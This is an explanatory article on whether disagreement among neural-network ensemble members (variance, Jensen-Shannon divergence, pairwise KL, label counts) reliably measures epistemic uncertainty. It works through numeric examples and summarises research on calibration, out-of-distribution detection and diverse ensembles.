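# Whether Ensemble Disagreement Still Measures Uncertainty When the Members Are Made Different on Purpose

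## What is ensemble disagreement, and why is it read as uncertainty?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, that predict the same thing from the same input. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' predictions, and its disagreement is how far apart those predictions are. Practitioners have combined models for decades because the average tends to be more accurate than a typical member. Using disagreement to judge how far to trust a neural network's prediction is more recent, and it depends on assumptions about how the members came to differ.

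Suppose three models estimate the probability that a skin lesion is malignant, and their outputs are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The ensemble averages them and predicts 0.6. A single model could also output 0.6, and a doctor who saw only that number could not tell the two cases apart. The separate outputs show that two members give malignancy a high probability and the third gives it a low one.

In most of the literature, ensemble members differ only by chance. The usual method, from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), is to train several networks (five by default) on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and order of training examples, and then average their predicted probabilities. In the paper's experiments, performance got worse when each network was trained on its own random resample of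 the data. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks perform worse with fewer of them. An ensemble whose members share architecture, data and objective and differ only in the random seed is called an ordinary, homogeneous or deep ensemble.

In a diverse ensemble, the designers deliberately make the members differ in architecture, training data, training signal, input features or outputs. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) makes a similar distinction between the implicit diversity that comes from random initialisation and the explicit diversity that designers add. It describes the need for explicit diversity, especially in large models, as debated.

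### Measuring the spread

A disagreement score is any number computed from how far apart the members' predictions for one input are. The simplest is variance, which is the average of the members' squared distances from their mean prediction. For the three lesion models, the variance is (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.127. Some software divides by one less than the number of members, which would give 0.19 for the same outputs.

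The other common scores come from information theory. Entropy measures how evenly a single distribution spreads probability across the possible answers. For a two-way question with probability p, it equals −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero at certainty and peaks at 0.69 nats for an even split (the nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. For probabilities p and q on a two-way question, it equals p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and swapping p and q can change its value. For example, it is 0.55 nats when p is 0.1 and q is 0.6, but 0.75 nats when they are swapped.

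| Member | Probability of malignancy | Squared distance from 0.6 | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence from the average (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.500 | 0.092 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.551 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.127 | 0.384 | 0.289 |

Jensen-Shannon disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members. The average prediction of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.673 nats, close to the maximum. The members' own predictions are much more confident, with an average entropy of 0.384 nats, so the disagreement is 0.289 nats. The last column of the table gives the same number because Jensen-Shannon disagreement always equals the members' mean KL divergence from the average prediction. Fredsgaard and Schmidt use this identity as their measure of diversity. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined disagreement as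 the sum of those divergences, not the mean, so their formula would give 0.87 here and would tend to grow with the number of members.

Many papers call Jensen-Shannon disagreement "mutual information" because it measures how much knowing which member was drawn at random would reveal about the predicted outcome. When all members output the same probability, knowing the member reveals nothing and the score is zero. Pairwise scores instead compare each member with every other member, without using the members' average. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists both pairwise and entropy-based scores. These scores can respond quite differently to the same predictions.

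### Uncertainty about the outcome and about the model

Three members that all output 0.6 would have the same average as the lesion models and the same entropy, 0.673 nats, but their variance and Jensen-Shannon disagreement would both be zero. The two ensembles represent different kinds of uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the outcome itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". A person who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but can look up the word in a dictionary, while nothing can settle the coin flip in advance. The paper also borrows the example of a weather forecaster who can be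 very certain that the chance of rain is 50%.

The usual convention for ensembles is to count the average entropy of the members' predictions as aleatoric uncertainty and the Jensen-Shannon disagreement between them as epistemic uncertainty. The two add up to the entropy of the average prediction. Variance can be split the same way. If the average prediction for a yes-or-no outcome is 0.6, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The outcome variances under the individual members' predictions average 0.113, and the variance of the members' probabilities is the remaining 0.127. When the models predict a quantity instead of a class, each member can output a mean and a variance. The average of the variances then counts as aleatoric and the variance of the means as epistemic.

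The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate perfectly once a second is available, so uncertainty that looked irreducible disappears. In a diverse ensemble whose members use different features, variation that looks like noise given one member's features may be predictable from another's.

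*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) reports both quantities for ensembles of 100 networks trained to forecast El Niño up to two years ahead from simulated ocean and wind data. Average member entropy was higher for forecasts that run through the northern spring, which are hard for every known method. McAfee and Barnes then took an ensemble trained only on data from 1850 to 1949 and ran it on a simulated warmer future. Its errors grew, and so did the disagreement, measured as variance across members. Disagreement was the more consistent sign of unfamiliar conditions, because average member entropy fell slightly for forecasts more than about ten months ahead, even though those forecasts had become worse.

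### Why spread is taken for epistemic uncertainty

Much of the theoretical case is Bayesian. A Bayesian analysis of a network begins with a prior distribution over its weights and updates it on the training data. The resulting posterior distribution favours weight settings that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. The ideal prediction averages over all settings w in proportion to their posterior probability given the data D:

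p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

If plausible weight settings give different predictions for input x, the data do not determine the answer at x, and this is epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so an ensemble replaces it with an equally weighted average over a few trained networks. If those networks were random draws from the posterior, their variance would estimate the posterior variance of the prediction, and their Jensen-Shannon disagreement would estimate the mutual information between the outcome and the weights.

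The Bayesian reading owes most to Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. They argued that the data only weakly constrain a modern network's weights, so many quite different settings fit well. Training runs from different seeds find several of these settings, and averaging over them approximates the integral above. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had presented their method as non-Bayesian. In their view, Bayesian averaging assumes that the true model is among the candidates and gradually selects it, whereas an ensemble combines models and can do better when none of them is true.

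Wilson and Izmailov wrote that an accurate predictive distribution does not require samples from the posterior, or even a faithful approximation to it. That may well be right, but their argument concerns the ensemble's average. It gives less support for reading the spread as uncertainty, because a few well-chosen networks can have a good average and still be much closer together, or further apart, than posterior draws would be.

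Later work often treats ensemble members as posterior samples anyway. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which studies when a model should decline to answer, treats them as a Monte Carlo sample from the posterior and interprets their variance accordingly. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) describes each member as something like a posterior sample but calls the method's formulation heuristic. McAfee and Barnes note that members sit only at local peaks of the posterior, so even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to it. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) says a decent approximation requires enough members with enough variability among them, but this does not imply that variability from any source is suitable.

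A less formal argument doesn't require a posterior. Training pushes every member towards the same outputs on the training examples, so the members should agree on inputs near those examples. Farther away, training doesn't constrain the outputs to match, and each member's output depends on random details of its own training run. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The members agreed most on the letter I, which resembles a 1, and disagreed more on images that looked less like digits.

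Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied the bootstrap, which refits a model many times on randomly reweighted versions of its data. They proved that Jensen-Shannon disagreement among the refitted models converges to the Bayesian mutual information as the data grow. They then separated the disagreement due to reweighting the data from the disagreement due to the random seed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the data part was about 11% of the seed part. It was about 30% on the much larger ImageNet, 37% on a set of news articles and 66% on a set of only 900 skin-lesion images. An ordinary ensemble closely reproduced the seed part on all four datasets, with rank correlations of 0.94 or more.

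An ordinary ensemble seems to capture most of what the bootstrap measures, and to miss the most where data are scarce. The convergence proof assumes that the true model is in the model family and that the data could identify its parameters, and Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. The proof also covers only disagreement that comes from random seeds, so it offers no guarantee for disagreement that a designer introduces by other means.

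Neither argument covers shared errors, which are mistakes that all members make together. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) divides epistemic uncertainty into variance, which is how much predictions scatter around their own average, and bias, which is how far that average lies from the truth. Ensemble methods mainly measure the variance. If all three lesion models output 0.9 and the lesion is benign, their disagreement is zero, so no disagreement score can detect the error. People build diverse ensembles partly in the hope that members of different design will share fewer errors.

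Variance always measures exactly how much averaging the members' predictions improves the Brier score. A forecast's Brier score is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of the squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. If the lesion is malignant, the three members have an average Brier score of 0.573 and the ensemble scores 0.320. If it is benign, the figures are 0.973 and 0.720. The gain is 0.253 in both cases, which is the variance summed over the two outcomes, but the ensemble's own error is more than twice as large if the lesion is benign. McAfee and Barnes stress this identity as a reason not to treat disagreement as a forecast of the ensemble's error.

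### The right size or the right order

The size of a reliable disagreement score may match the size of the errors, or the score may only rank inputs correctly, with likely errors above likely correct answers. In a level failure, the score has the wrong size but still ranks inputs correctly, while in a ranking failure it no longer ranks them correctly.

Calibration tests whether the size of a stated uncertainty is right. A classifier is well calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct, and expected calibration error averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions. This test applies to the ensemble's averaged probability. A Jensen-Shannon disagreement of 0.29 nats doesn't correspond to a frequency in this way, so a user has to learn from past cases what it implies. For numerical predictions, a calibrated variance matches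 the average squared error on inputs that receive that variance. Interval coverage is a similar test of whether the true value falls inside a 90% interval 90% of the time. Intervals can have the right coverage on average but not for a particular group of inputs, so statisticians distinguish marginal coverage from the stricter conditional coverage.

Several measures look at order:

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
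- The false positive rate at 95% detection sets the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the errors, then counts the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake.
- The risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among the answers that remain when a system withholds those with the highest scores. A smaller area under it is better, although that area also depends on how accurate the ensemble was to begin with.

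The first two measures work equally well for separating familiar inputs from out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data). All three measures depend only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave them unchanged. Jain and Bates remark that many downstream tasks also depend only on this order.

A system that abstains on the tenth of its cases with the most disagreement, or sends them to a human reviewer, only needs to rank cases by disagreement. If it uses a fixed cut-off instead, such as 0.2 nats, the amount of disagreement matters too, because a general rise would send reviewers many more cases that are no riskier than before. The same is true of an alarm that flags inputs as unfamiliar when disagreement exceeds a set level.

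Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, relies most directly on the size of the disagreement. Designers sometimes train an ensemble to predict the reward and subtract a multiple of the members' spread, so that the system gains little from actions whose predicted rewards conflict. If three members predict rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 0.36. Subtracting it once leaves 0.24. Doubling every spread while keeping the averages the same would lower this penalised reward to −0.11, and the system might choose a different action even though the ranking of inputs by disagreement had not changed.

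## What does each disagreement score respond to?

Ensemble software may report disagreement as a variance, a divergence or a count of differing labels. These scores can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. The table shows the probability of "yes" from each member in five pairs answering a yes-or-no question. KL(p‖q) is the KL divergence of the first member's prediction p from the second member's prediction q.

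| Probabilities p and q | Variance | Jensen-Shannon (nats) | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | Top labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.020 | Different |
| 0.89 and 0.99 | 0.0025 | 0.026 | 0.169 | 0.081 | Same |
| 0.80 and 0.99 | 0.0090 | 0.058 | 0.429 | 0.181 | Same |
| 0.5 and 10⁻⁶ | 0.0625 | 0.216 | 6.2 | 0.69 | First undecided |
| 0.5 and 10⁻¹² | 0.0625 | 0.216 | 13.1 | 0.69 | First undecided |

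### Variance and Jensen-Shannon disagreement

Suppose member m gives class k the probability p_m(k), and the average over all M members is p̄(k). The variance for that class is

V(k) = (1/M) Σ_m (p_m(k) − p̄(k))²

Variance depends only on the distances between the members' probabilities, so the first two pairs in the table get the same score. Its maximum does depend on the average, because V(k) cannot exceed p̄(k)(1 − p̄(k)), which is 0.25 when the average is 0.5 and about 0.01 when the average is 0.01. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, point out that variance therefore nearly vanishes for rare classes, however much the members disagree about them. If one member in a hundred is certain that a patient has a rare disease and the other 99 rule it out, the variance is 0.0099, slightly less than the 0.01 for two members at 0.6 and 0.4.

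Jensen-Shannon disagreement gives unlikely classes more weight. In the same notation it is

J = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

where H is entropy. Toure and Stephens show that when the members are close together, J is roughly half the sum over classes of V(k)/p̄(k). Dividing by a small average probability makes the score larger, which is why the pair at 0.89 and 0.99 has five times the Jensen-Shannon disagreement of the pair at 0.55 and 0.45. In the rare-disease example J is 0.056 nats, almost three times its value for members at 0.6 and 0.4. Jain and Bates derived the same ratio for Bayesian mutual information with large datasets, where it shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples.

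*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) relates the two scores through proper losses, which are scoring rules under which a forecaster does best by reporting its true belief. Each proper loss has its own entropy, and the entropy of the members' average prediction exceeds the average entropy of their individual predictions by a measure of disagreement. This measure is Jensen-Shannon disagreement for the logarithmic loss and the variance summed over the classes for the Brier score. Choosing between the scores therefore means choosing how to penalise errors, and the logarithmic loss penalises confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does.

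### Differences in confidence count as disagreement

If two members assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.80 to "yes", both answer "yes", and their Jensen-Shannon disagreement is 0.058 nats. Members at 0.55 and 0.45 give opposite answers, but their disagreement is only 0.005 nats. Variance is also higher for the first pair, but by a factor of 3.6 instead of about 11.5.

A gap in confidence can appear without any difference in what the members have learned. Fredsgaard and Schmidt describe temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 lowers the network's confidence but never changes its top label. Dividing by about 3.3 turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.80. A network paired with a rescaled copy of itself would therefore produce 0.058 nats of disagreement on such an input, even though the two would choose the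 same label for every input. (Designers can also use rescaling to remove unwanted gaps.)

Such a gap is sometimes meaningful. One member's probability of a "no" is 1% and the other's is 20%, and a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy might act differently on the two figures. But the score can't be used to tell whether the gap comes from evidence about this patient or from a tendency in one member's predictions on every input.

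### Ceilings, and members that are all unsure

Jensen-Shannon disagreement among M ensemble members cannot exceed ln M. The average contains a 1/M share of each member's prediction, so no member can give a class more than M times the average probability for that class, and each member's KL divergence from the average is at most ln M. Five members reach this limit, 1.61 nats, when each is certain of a different class. The score also cannot exceed ln K for K classes. With 1,000 classes that limit is 6.9 nats, so the lower limit of 1.61 still applies to five members.

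Scores from ensembles of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) tested several kinds of ensemble on images of handwritten digits and small photographs, and rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1. Size had the largest effect on a method that samples its members from an approximate posterior, when it was given only 1% of the digit data. Disagreement averaged 0.58 with five members and 0.77 with ten, while average member entropy stayed at 0.009, according to the supplement. Each member was almost certain, but the members contradicted one another, so the smaller ensemble scored close to its maximum possible score, which is 0.70 if 1 on this scale stands for ln 10. Wimmer and colleagues call the results quite robust in less extreme settings, although the five-member figure was lower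 in every case.

The members' own uncertainty also limits J. The entropy of the average cannot exceed ln K, so J can be at most ln K minus the average member entropy. If the members of a two-class ensemble have an average entropy of 0.6 nats, J cannot exceed 0.093 nats. With more classes, J can be low even when no two members choose the same label. Suppose three members each favour a different class, giving it a probability of 0.5 and the other two classes 0.25 each. J is then only 0.059 nats, almost the same as for the pair at 0.80 and 0.99 that agreed. Gillis and Trappenberg cite low scores for members that are "diffuse but distinct" as the main weakness of mutual information.

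Wimmer and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they shrank the digit images. In an ordinary ensemble of ten networks, disagreement rose from 0.003 at full resolution to 0.011 at a quarter of it, then fell to 0.006 at a twentieth, where the digits are barely visible. Average member entropy rose throughout, from 0.005 to 0.76. The low disagreement is defensible here because the smallest images don't contain enough information for even a better model to identify the digit. But a user who looked only at disagreement would have rated these images as safer than the quarter-size ones.

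The extreme case is an ensemble whose members all output 0.5 and so do not disagree. *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI* (Tan, Jin and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to argue that the ensemble's average is a better guide to uncertainty than its variance. The paper also proves a version of the claim, assuming that the members' outputs for each patient follow a beta distribution whose two parameters have the same sum for all patients. Under that assumption, the true variance depends only on the average, so it cannot add information, and the variance estimated from finitely many members is noisier than the estimated average. The assumption rules out the case where disagreement would be most useful, in which two patients have the same average but different spreads.

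### Pairwise KL divergence

Pairwise KL is the average divergence over all ordered pairs of members:

K = (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j KL(p_i‖p_j)

For the lesion models of the first section, which output 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the mean pairwise KL divergence is 0.68 nats. This mean includes the comparison of each member with itself, which is always zero. Some software leaves those comparisons out, which raises the mean to 1.02 nats.

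Pairwise KL has no upper bound. If one member outputs 0.5 and another 10⁻⁶, the KL from the first to the second is 6.2 nats, and lowering the second probability to 10⁻¹² raises it to 13.1. The average prediction stays at 0.25 and no decision changes. The effect is smaller in larger ensembles but does not disappear. If four members output 0.5 and a fifth moves from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², K doubles from 1.1 to 2.2 nats, while Jensen-Shannon disagreement stays at 0.12. Some programs set a minimum probability to avoid infinite values, and that minimum then determines the largest possible score.

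KL divergence also depends on the direction of the comparison. KL(p‖q) averages ln(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p, so it is large when an outcome is plausible under p but nearly impossible under q. With the undecided member as p and the confident one as q, it is 6.2 or 13.1 nats, but swapping them gives only 0.69. Averaging over all ordered pairs makes the score symmetric, but the larger values still dominate it.

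*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) organises the possible scores by direction, with the model that makes the prediction first and a stand-in for the unknown true model second. The stand-in may be one chosen network, the ensemble average, or each member in turn. Only the average guarantees a finite score. In experiments with ordinary ten-member ensembles on four image datasets, the best score depended on which model made the prediction. The experiments measured accuracy on the remaining answers as the system withheld up to half of them. When a single network made the predictions, its mean KL divergence from all members did slightly better than mutual information (88.23% against 88.12%). When the ensemble average made them, the same score did worse than mutual information (89.17% against 90.07%).

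Pairwise KL equals Jensen-Shannon disagreement plus reverse mutual information, which is the mean of KL(p̄‖p_m). For the lesion models this is 0.29 + 0.39 = 0.68. Jensen-Shannon disagreement is always finite, but reverse mutual information is infinite if one member gives zero probability to an outcome that another member allows. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a single unlikely class can dominate the pairwise score in this way and narrow the margin between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They describe a bounded alternative that averages the Jensen-Shannon disagreement of each pair. It is symmetric, and no pair can contribute more than ln 2. Like pairwise KL, it needs about M² comparisons, and they do not claim that it detects unfamiliar inputs better.

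### Counting labels

The simplest scores ignore probabilities and look only at each member's top label. The disagreement rate is the share of pairs whose labels differ:

R = (number of pairs with different labels) / (M(M − 1)/2)

For the lesion models, R is 2/3. R can reach 1 only if there are at least as many classes as members. With two classes and ten members, R is highest when the members split evenly, because 25 of the 45 pairs then disagree, which gives 0.56.

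Another score counts the different labels the members choose. It ranges from 1 to M, or to the number of classes if that is smaller. It ignores how many members choose each label, so a nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split both score 2. The Predictive Diversity Score, which researchers have used with members trained to disagree, is a version of this count that uses the members' probabilities instead of their chosen labels.

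Neither label score changes when members become more or less confident, unless a label flips. Near a tie, a tiny difference in probability is enough to change the label. Two members that give the same class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 therefore count as disagreeing completely, while two at 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreeing completely.

*LoMETab* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of score, pairwise KL divergence and label disagreement, in an ensemble of 32 networks that share most of their weights, with two settings that control how far the members differ. On a particle-physics dataset, the lowest-diversity setting gave a pairwise KL of 0.0001 to 0.0002 nats, and any two members chose different labels on about 1% of test cases or fewer. Stronger settings raised pairwise KL several hundredfold, to 0.063 nats, and the strongest raised label disagreement to between 14% and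 17%. On census data, label disagreement reached only 5% to 6%. The two scores rose together, but a hundredfold increase in KL does not imply a similar increase in label disagreement.

### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues object to reading Jensen-Shannon disagreement, or mutual information, as epistemic uncertainty at all. They imagine a learner with beliefs about an unknown probability, such as the chance that a coin lands heads, and list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. It should be largest when every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. It should not change when the learner's beliefs shift up or down without changing in spread, and it should not fall when they spread out around the same average.

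Mutual information lacks the first property. It is 0.28 bits, out of a possible 1, for a learner that considers all values of the coin's bias equally plausible. It reaches 1 bit for a learner that is sure the coin always lands the same way but does not know which. Wimmer and colleagues argue that this second learner knows a great deal, and conclude that the score is "more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance".

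Mutual information also lacks the second property. Beliefs spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 score 0.04 bits, but beliefs spread evenly over the same width from 0.45 to 0.85 score 0.08. It does have the third property, because entropy is concave, so spreading beliefs around a fixed average always raises mutual information. Wimmer and colleagues wrongly say that it lacks this property, and Toure and Stephens repeat the claim. Wimmer and colleagues' example changes the average from 0.7 to 0.5, so it does not test the property.

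Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, agree that mutual information is flawed, but for a different reason. Mutual information compares each member with the ensemble average, as if the average were the true model. But any of the members might be the true model, and possibly no single plausible model makes the same predictions as the average. They therefore recommend pairwise KL, which treats each member in turn as the possible true model.

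They also reject the view that ignorance should peak when every value is equally plausible. Their example is a machine with a button that always lights the same lamp, either red or green. Before the first press, there are two possible models, one predicting red with certainty and the other green. A single press removes all the uncertainty. They argue that, for a prediction, the number of possible models matters less than how different their predictions are. Pairwise KL is infinite in this case, which they consider correct. The infinite score is awkward in practice because every input on which two members contradict each other with certainty gets the same score, whether one member in ten disagrees with the rest or five do.

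Their tests on ImageNet gave pairwise KL mixed support. For four kinds of ensemble, they used AUROC to measure how well each score separated ordinary photographs from naturally occurring images that fool classifiers. When the members shared everything but the last layer, pairwise KL scored 0.813 and mutual information 0.694. When the members were entirely separate pre-trained networks, mutual information was ahead, 0.890 to 0.880. On out-of-distribution images, the two scores were practically tied for the separate networks, at 0.718 and 0.717. Pairwise KL therefore had no advantage with the separate networks, the ensemble most like a diverse one.

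The 2024 experiments by Schweighofer and colleagues were less favourable. A small network learned to classify digits, starting from 20 labelled images, and in each round received labels for the five images with the highest score. The images selected by pairwise KL and reverse mutual information were the least useful, and mutual information was the best of the disagreement scores. No score was best on every task tested.

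Other replies defend the original score or take a different approach. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, a 2024 paper that builds on the criticism, treats each class as its own yes-or-no question. Variance then has the second property, since shifting beliefs does not change it. Toure and Stephens reply that this is why variance understates disagreement about rare classes, and that a score must depend on the average to avoid the problem. Variance also lacks the first property, since it is 0.25 for the learner with the one-sided coin and 0.083 for the learner that considers all values equally plausible. Alamri and colleagues doubt that lists of desirable properties can settle which measure to use, because they hold that the measure follows from the loss the user chooses.

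A diverse ensemble's disagreement score seems safer to read as conflict among the members than as epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) notes that mutual information is meaningful as epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified. Designers who pick members by hand have in effect chosen the prior, usually for reasons other than specifying it well. The score still measures conflict among the members' outputs, whatever the prior.

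### Which scores a confidence gap moves most

The scores differ in how large they can get when two members choose the same label with different confidence. In a two-class problem, the extreme case is one member giving that label a probability just above 0.5 and the other giving it a probability of 1. Variance then approaches 0.0625, a quarter of its maximum, and Jensen-Shannon disagreement approaches 0.216 nats, 31% of its maximum. Pairwise KL grows without limit as the second member's probability approaches 1. The disagreement rate and the count of distinct labels stay at their minimum.

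Sensitivity to confidence matters most when some members are consistently more confident than others. Pairwise KL can then rank inputs mainly by how close the most confident member's probability is to zero or one, and Jensen-Shannon disagreement can mix these differences in confidence with real conflict between predictions. Scores based only on predicted labels avoid this problem, but they treat probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 the same, and with five members and two classes the disagreement rate can only be 0, 0.4 or 0.6.

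## How reliable is disagreement in an ordinary ensemble?

Practitioners use disagreement mainly to detect unfamiliar inputs and likely errors. Even in ordinary ensembles, it often does worse at both than simpler scores such as average member entropy. It does better in some cases, mostly when each member is confident.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five ResNet-50s (standard convolutional image classifiers) from different seeds. The familiar images came from ImageNet-200, a selection of 200 ImageNet classes. The unfamiliar images came from nine other collections, including nature photographs (iNaturalist), textures, medical images and random noise. The table gives the false positive rate at 95% detection, in percent, for four of the collections and for the average of all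 nine. A score that ranked images at random would have a false positive rate of 95%.

| Unfamiliar images | Entropy of a single network | Average member entropy | Entropy of the average prediction | Jensen-Shannon disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 59.22 | 52.31 | 57.19 | 90.05 |
| Caltech-45 | 63.96 | 59.31 | 60.04 | 79.36 |
| Openimage-O | 70.76 | 66.50 | 67.75 | 78.40 |
| Near-ImageNet-200 | 82.33 | 80.40 | 80.85 | 84.18 |
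| Mean of all nine | 62.12 | 57.48 | 57.97 | 78.84 |

On iNaturalist, disagreement was only slightly better than chance, while the entropy of a single network gave 59%. The gap is smaller across all thresholds, with an AUROC of 0.82 for disagreement and 0.90 for the single network's entropy.

Disagreement failed because each network already tended to give high-entropy predictions on unfamiliar images, which left the members little room to disagree. Many of the images with the highest average member entropy therefore had low disagreement. The entropy of the average prediction, which combines the two scores, did slightly worse than average member entropy alone in every row of the table. Adding disagreement did help on the texture images.

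The main exception was ImageNet-O, where disagreement was the best score. This dataset contains images that a trained ResNet classifies confidently although they belong to none of its classes. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were individually confident about these images, which allowed them to disagree. They cite a similar result in machine translation, where disagreement detects when models confidently copy a sentence instead of translating it.

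The ensemble was still a better detector than a single network. Xia and Bouganis explain that each network makes different mistakes when its entropy is used to detect unfamiliar images, and that averaging five entropies cancels some of them. This explanation does not refer to disagreement. Averaging should also help any other score that works well in a single network, so they tried energy, which is computed from a network's raw outputs before conversion to probabilities. Averaged over the members, energy had a mean false positive rate of 43.38%, the lowest in the comparison, against 47.71% for one network.

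### Disagreement when member uncertainty is held fixed

Ensemble members usually disagree more on test images that differ from the training images. But each member also tends to be less certain about those images, and this may explain the extra disagreement. To separate the two effects, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were, on average, equally uncertain. If disagreement were a separate sign of unfamiliarity, it should still have been higher on the unfamiliar images.

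The experiments used ensembles of ten convolutional architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The shifted images were newly collected versions of the test sets, pictures of the same classes from another source, and artificially corrupted pictures. Variance was higher on the shifted images overall, but at a fixed level of average member uncertainty the difference was only about 1% in the main examples, and in many cases it was not statistically significant. Measuring disagreement with Jensen-Shannon divergence gave the same result. A few differences were larger, such as for one network on the noisiest images, but they followed no consistent pattern.

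For comparison, Abe and colleagues ran the same test on a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model whose posterior variance has an exact formula. On a small artificial problem, its variance was clearly higher outside the range of the training data, even among inputs with equal noise. They conclude that ensemble members should not be treated as true posterior samples.

The result means that disagreement adds little information beyond the average member uncertainty, though disagreement may still rise on shifted data. The shifted images still belonged to classes the networks had learned, which is a milder change than the new classes in the ImageNet-200 experiment.

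Abe and colleagues also investigated what the variance does track. It equals the improvement in Brier score from averaging the members' predictions, so they compared that improvement on each image with the improvement from using a larger network. For an ensemble of four ResNet-18s and a single, wider network of similar accuracy, the correlation was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on newly collected ones. Members therefore tend to disagree on the images where a larger network would do better.

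Abe and colleagues also tested ensembles of mixed architectures. They sorted 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks by accuracy, then formed ensembles of four networks drawn at random from the same accuracy band. These ensembles performed on shifted images about as well as their performance on familiar images predicted, so they were no more robust than single networks. This check covered only robustness and did not repeat the fixed-uncertainty comparison, so disagreement between different architectures may still carry information that disagreement between networks that differ only in their random seed does not.

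### When training makes the members converge

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) argues that disagreement depends on how the members were trained rather than on what is unknown. The argument rests on two theorems about different training regimes.

The first uses an example with two kinds of question, A and B. A hidden coin flip decides whether the answer to B is "yes" with probability 0.9 or 0.1. All the available data concern A, whose answers are fair coin flips that reveal nothing about B. The best forecast for B is therefore 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Knowing the result of the hidden flip would lower the entropy to 0.325 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is epistemic uncertainty. More data about A cannot reduce it, but a single answer to B would reduce it a great deal.

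If an ensemble sampled from the posterior, half its members would output 0.9 for B and half 0.1, and their Jensen-Shannon disagreement would be the correct 0.368 nats. But training rewards each member for making the best single forecast, which is 0.5. Young's theorem makes three assumptions:

- The models can represent the best forecast, and no other forecast has an equally low expected loss.
- With enough training, every member approaches that forecast, whatever its seed.
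- The disagreement score is bounded, changes continuously with the members' predictions, and is zero when they are identical.

Under these assumptions, disagreement falls to zero while the epistemic uncertainty stays the same. Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.3681. Fully converged members would give the right forecast and the right total entropy, but the usual split would count all 0.693 nats as aleatoric.

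This theorem doesn't apply to the usual deep ensemble. The expected loss in the first assumption averages over many versions of the problem, with the hidden coin flipped again each time and the answer to B included in the loss. That fits models trained across many tasks, which learn to forecast well from whatever data they are given. An ensemble trained once on data about A would get no training signal about B, so nothing would push its members towards 0.5.

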